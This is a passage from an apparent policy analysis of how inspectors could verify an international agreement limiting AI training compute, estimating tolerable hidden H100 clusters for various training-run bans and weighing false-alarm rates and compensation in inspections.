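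Which trend matters more depends on what governments fear. The falling share is reassuring if they worry that a violator will overtake its rivals. If they worry that anyone might build a model above some dangerous level, it doesn't matter how many chips everyone else has. A successful agreement could also remove that reassurance, because limits on training and chip production would slow the growth that makes old chips less important.

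### How large a hidden cluster to tolerate

Inspectors can work out how many hidden chips are tolerable from the limit they are trying to enforce. They can start with the number of H100s that would reach the limit in a year. They could then halve that number, because a violator may split a run between hidden and declared chips. Finally, they could divide by three, the factor by which algorithms are expected to improve before the next review.

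| Banned run (operations) | H100s that reach it in a year | With half reserved for declared chips | After a threefold improvement in algorithms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ | 80,000 | 40,000 | 13,000 |
| 10²⁶ | 8,000 | 4,000 | 1,300 |
| 10²⁵ | 800 | 400 | 130 |
| 10²⁴ | 80 | 40 | 13 |

Only the first result exceeds the roughly 10,000 H100s that satellites can reliably detect when nobody is hiding them. The last is close to the 16 H100-equivalents that the MIRI draft allows outside monitored facilities. For anything below 10²⁷, inspectors would need chip records, informants or many visits in addition to satellites.

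Koopmanschap and Barten use "enforcement breaking point" for the limit at which a policy stops working, and they expect the search for hidden chips to reach that point before other parts of an agreement do. If the number of hidden chips an agreement can tolerate is smaller than inspectors can measure, governments have to spend more on inspection, accept less confidence or choose a rule they can verify.

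The MIRI draft schedules a review conference every three years, though its technical body can revise many of the details sooner if the governing council doesn't object. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the tolerable cluster for a ban at 10²⁶ would shrink from 4,000 H100s to about 150 between conferences. The draft also restricts research on algorithms, which might slow that decline.

### Who pays for false alarms

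Inspectors can catch more violators by acting on weaker evidence, but they will also accuse more honest operators. Suppose that each of the three checks at the start of this section raises a false alarm for 5 percent of honest operators and that all alarms are independent.

| When inspectors open an investigation | Hidden clusters they find | Honest operators they investigate |
|---|---|---|
| One check raises an alarm | 90% | 14% |
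| At least two do | 55% | 0.7% |
| All three do | 15% | 0.01% |

The choice also determines who is harmed by mistakes. Acting on a single alarm means that honest operators lose computing time and may have to reveal commercial secrets, while waiting for all three checks to agree exposes other countries to the risk from clusters that inspectors miss. A reasonable compromise is to ask questions after one alarm but require at least two independent alarms before imposing penalties.

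Several alarms can have the same cause, just as several failures can. A cryptocurrency mine may attract attention through its power use, heat and cooling equipment, but these are all signs of one electrical load, so inspectors shouldn't treat them as three independent reasons to suspect AI training.

A false alarm does the most harm if a government responds with force. Under the MIRI draft, a state that sabotages or attacks a suspected site has to explain publicly what it targeted and why. Other members agree not to retaliate if the action meets the agreement's requirements. The article on these actions includes no compensation for a country that another member attacks by mistake. For ordinary investigations, members could pay operators for lost computing time when inspectors find nothing. The countries that want greater assurance would then bear part of the cost, and honest operators would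 have less reason to resist visits.
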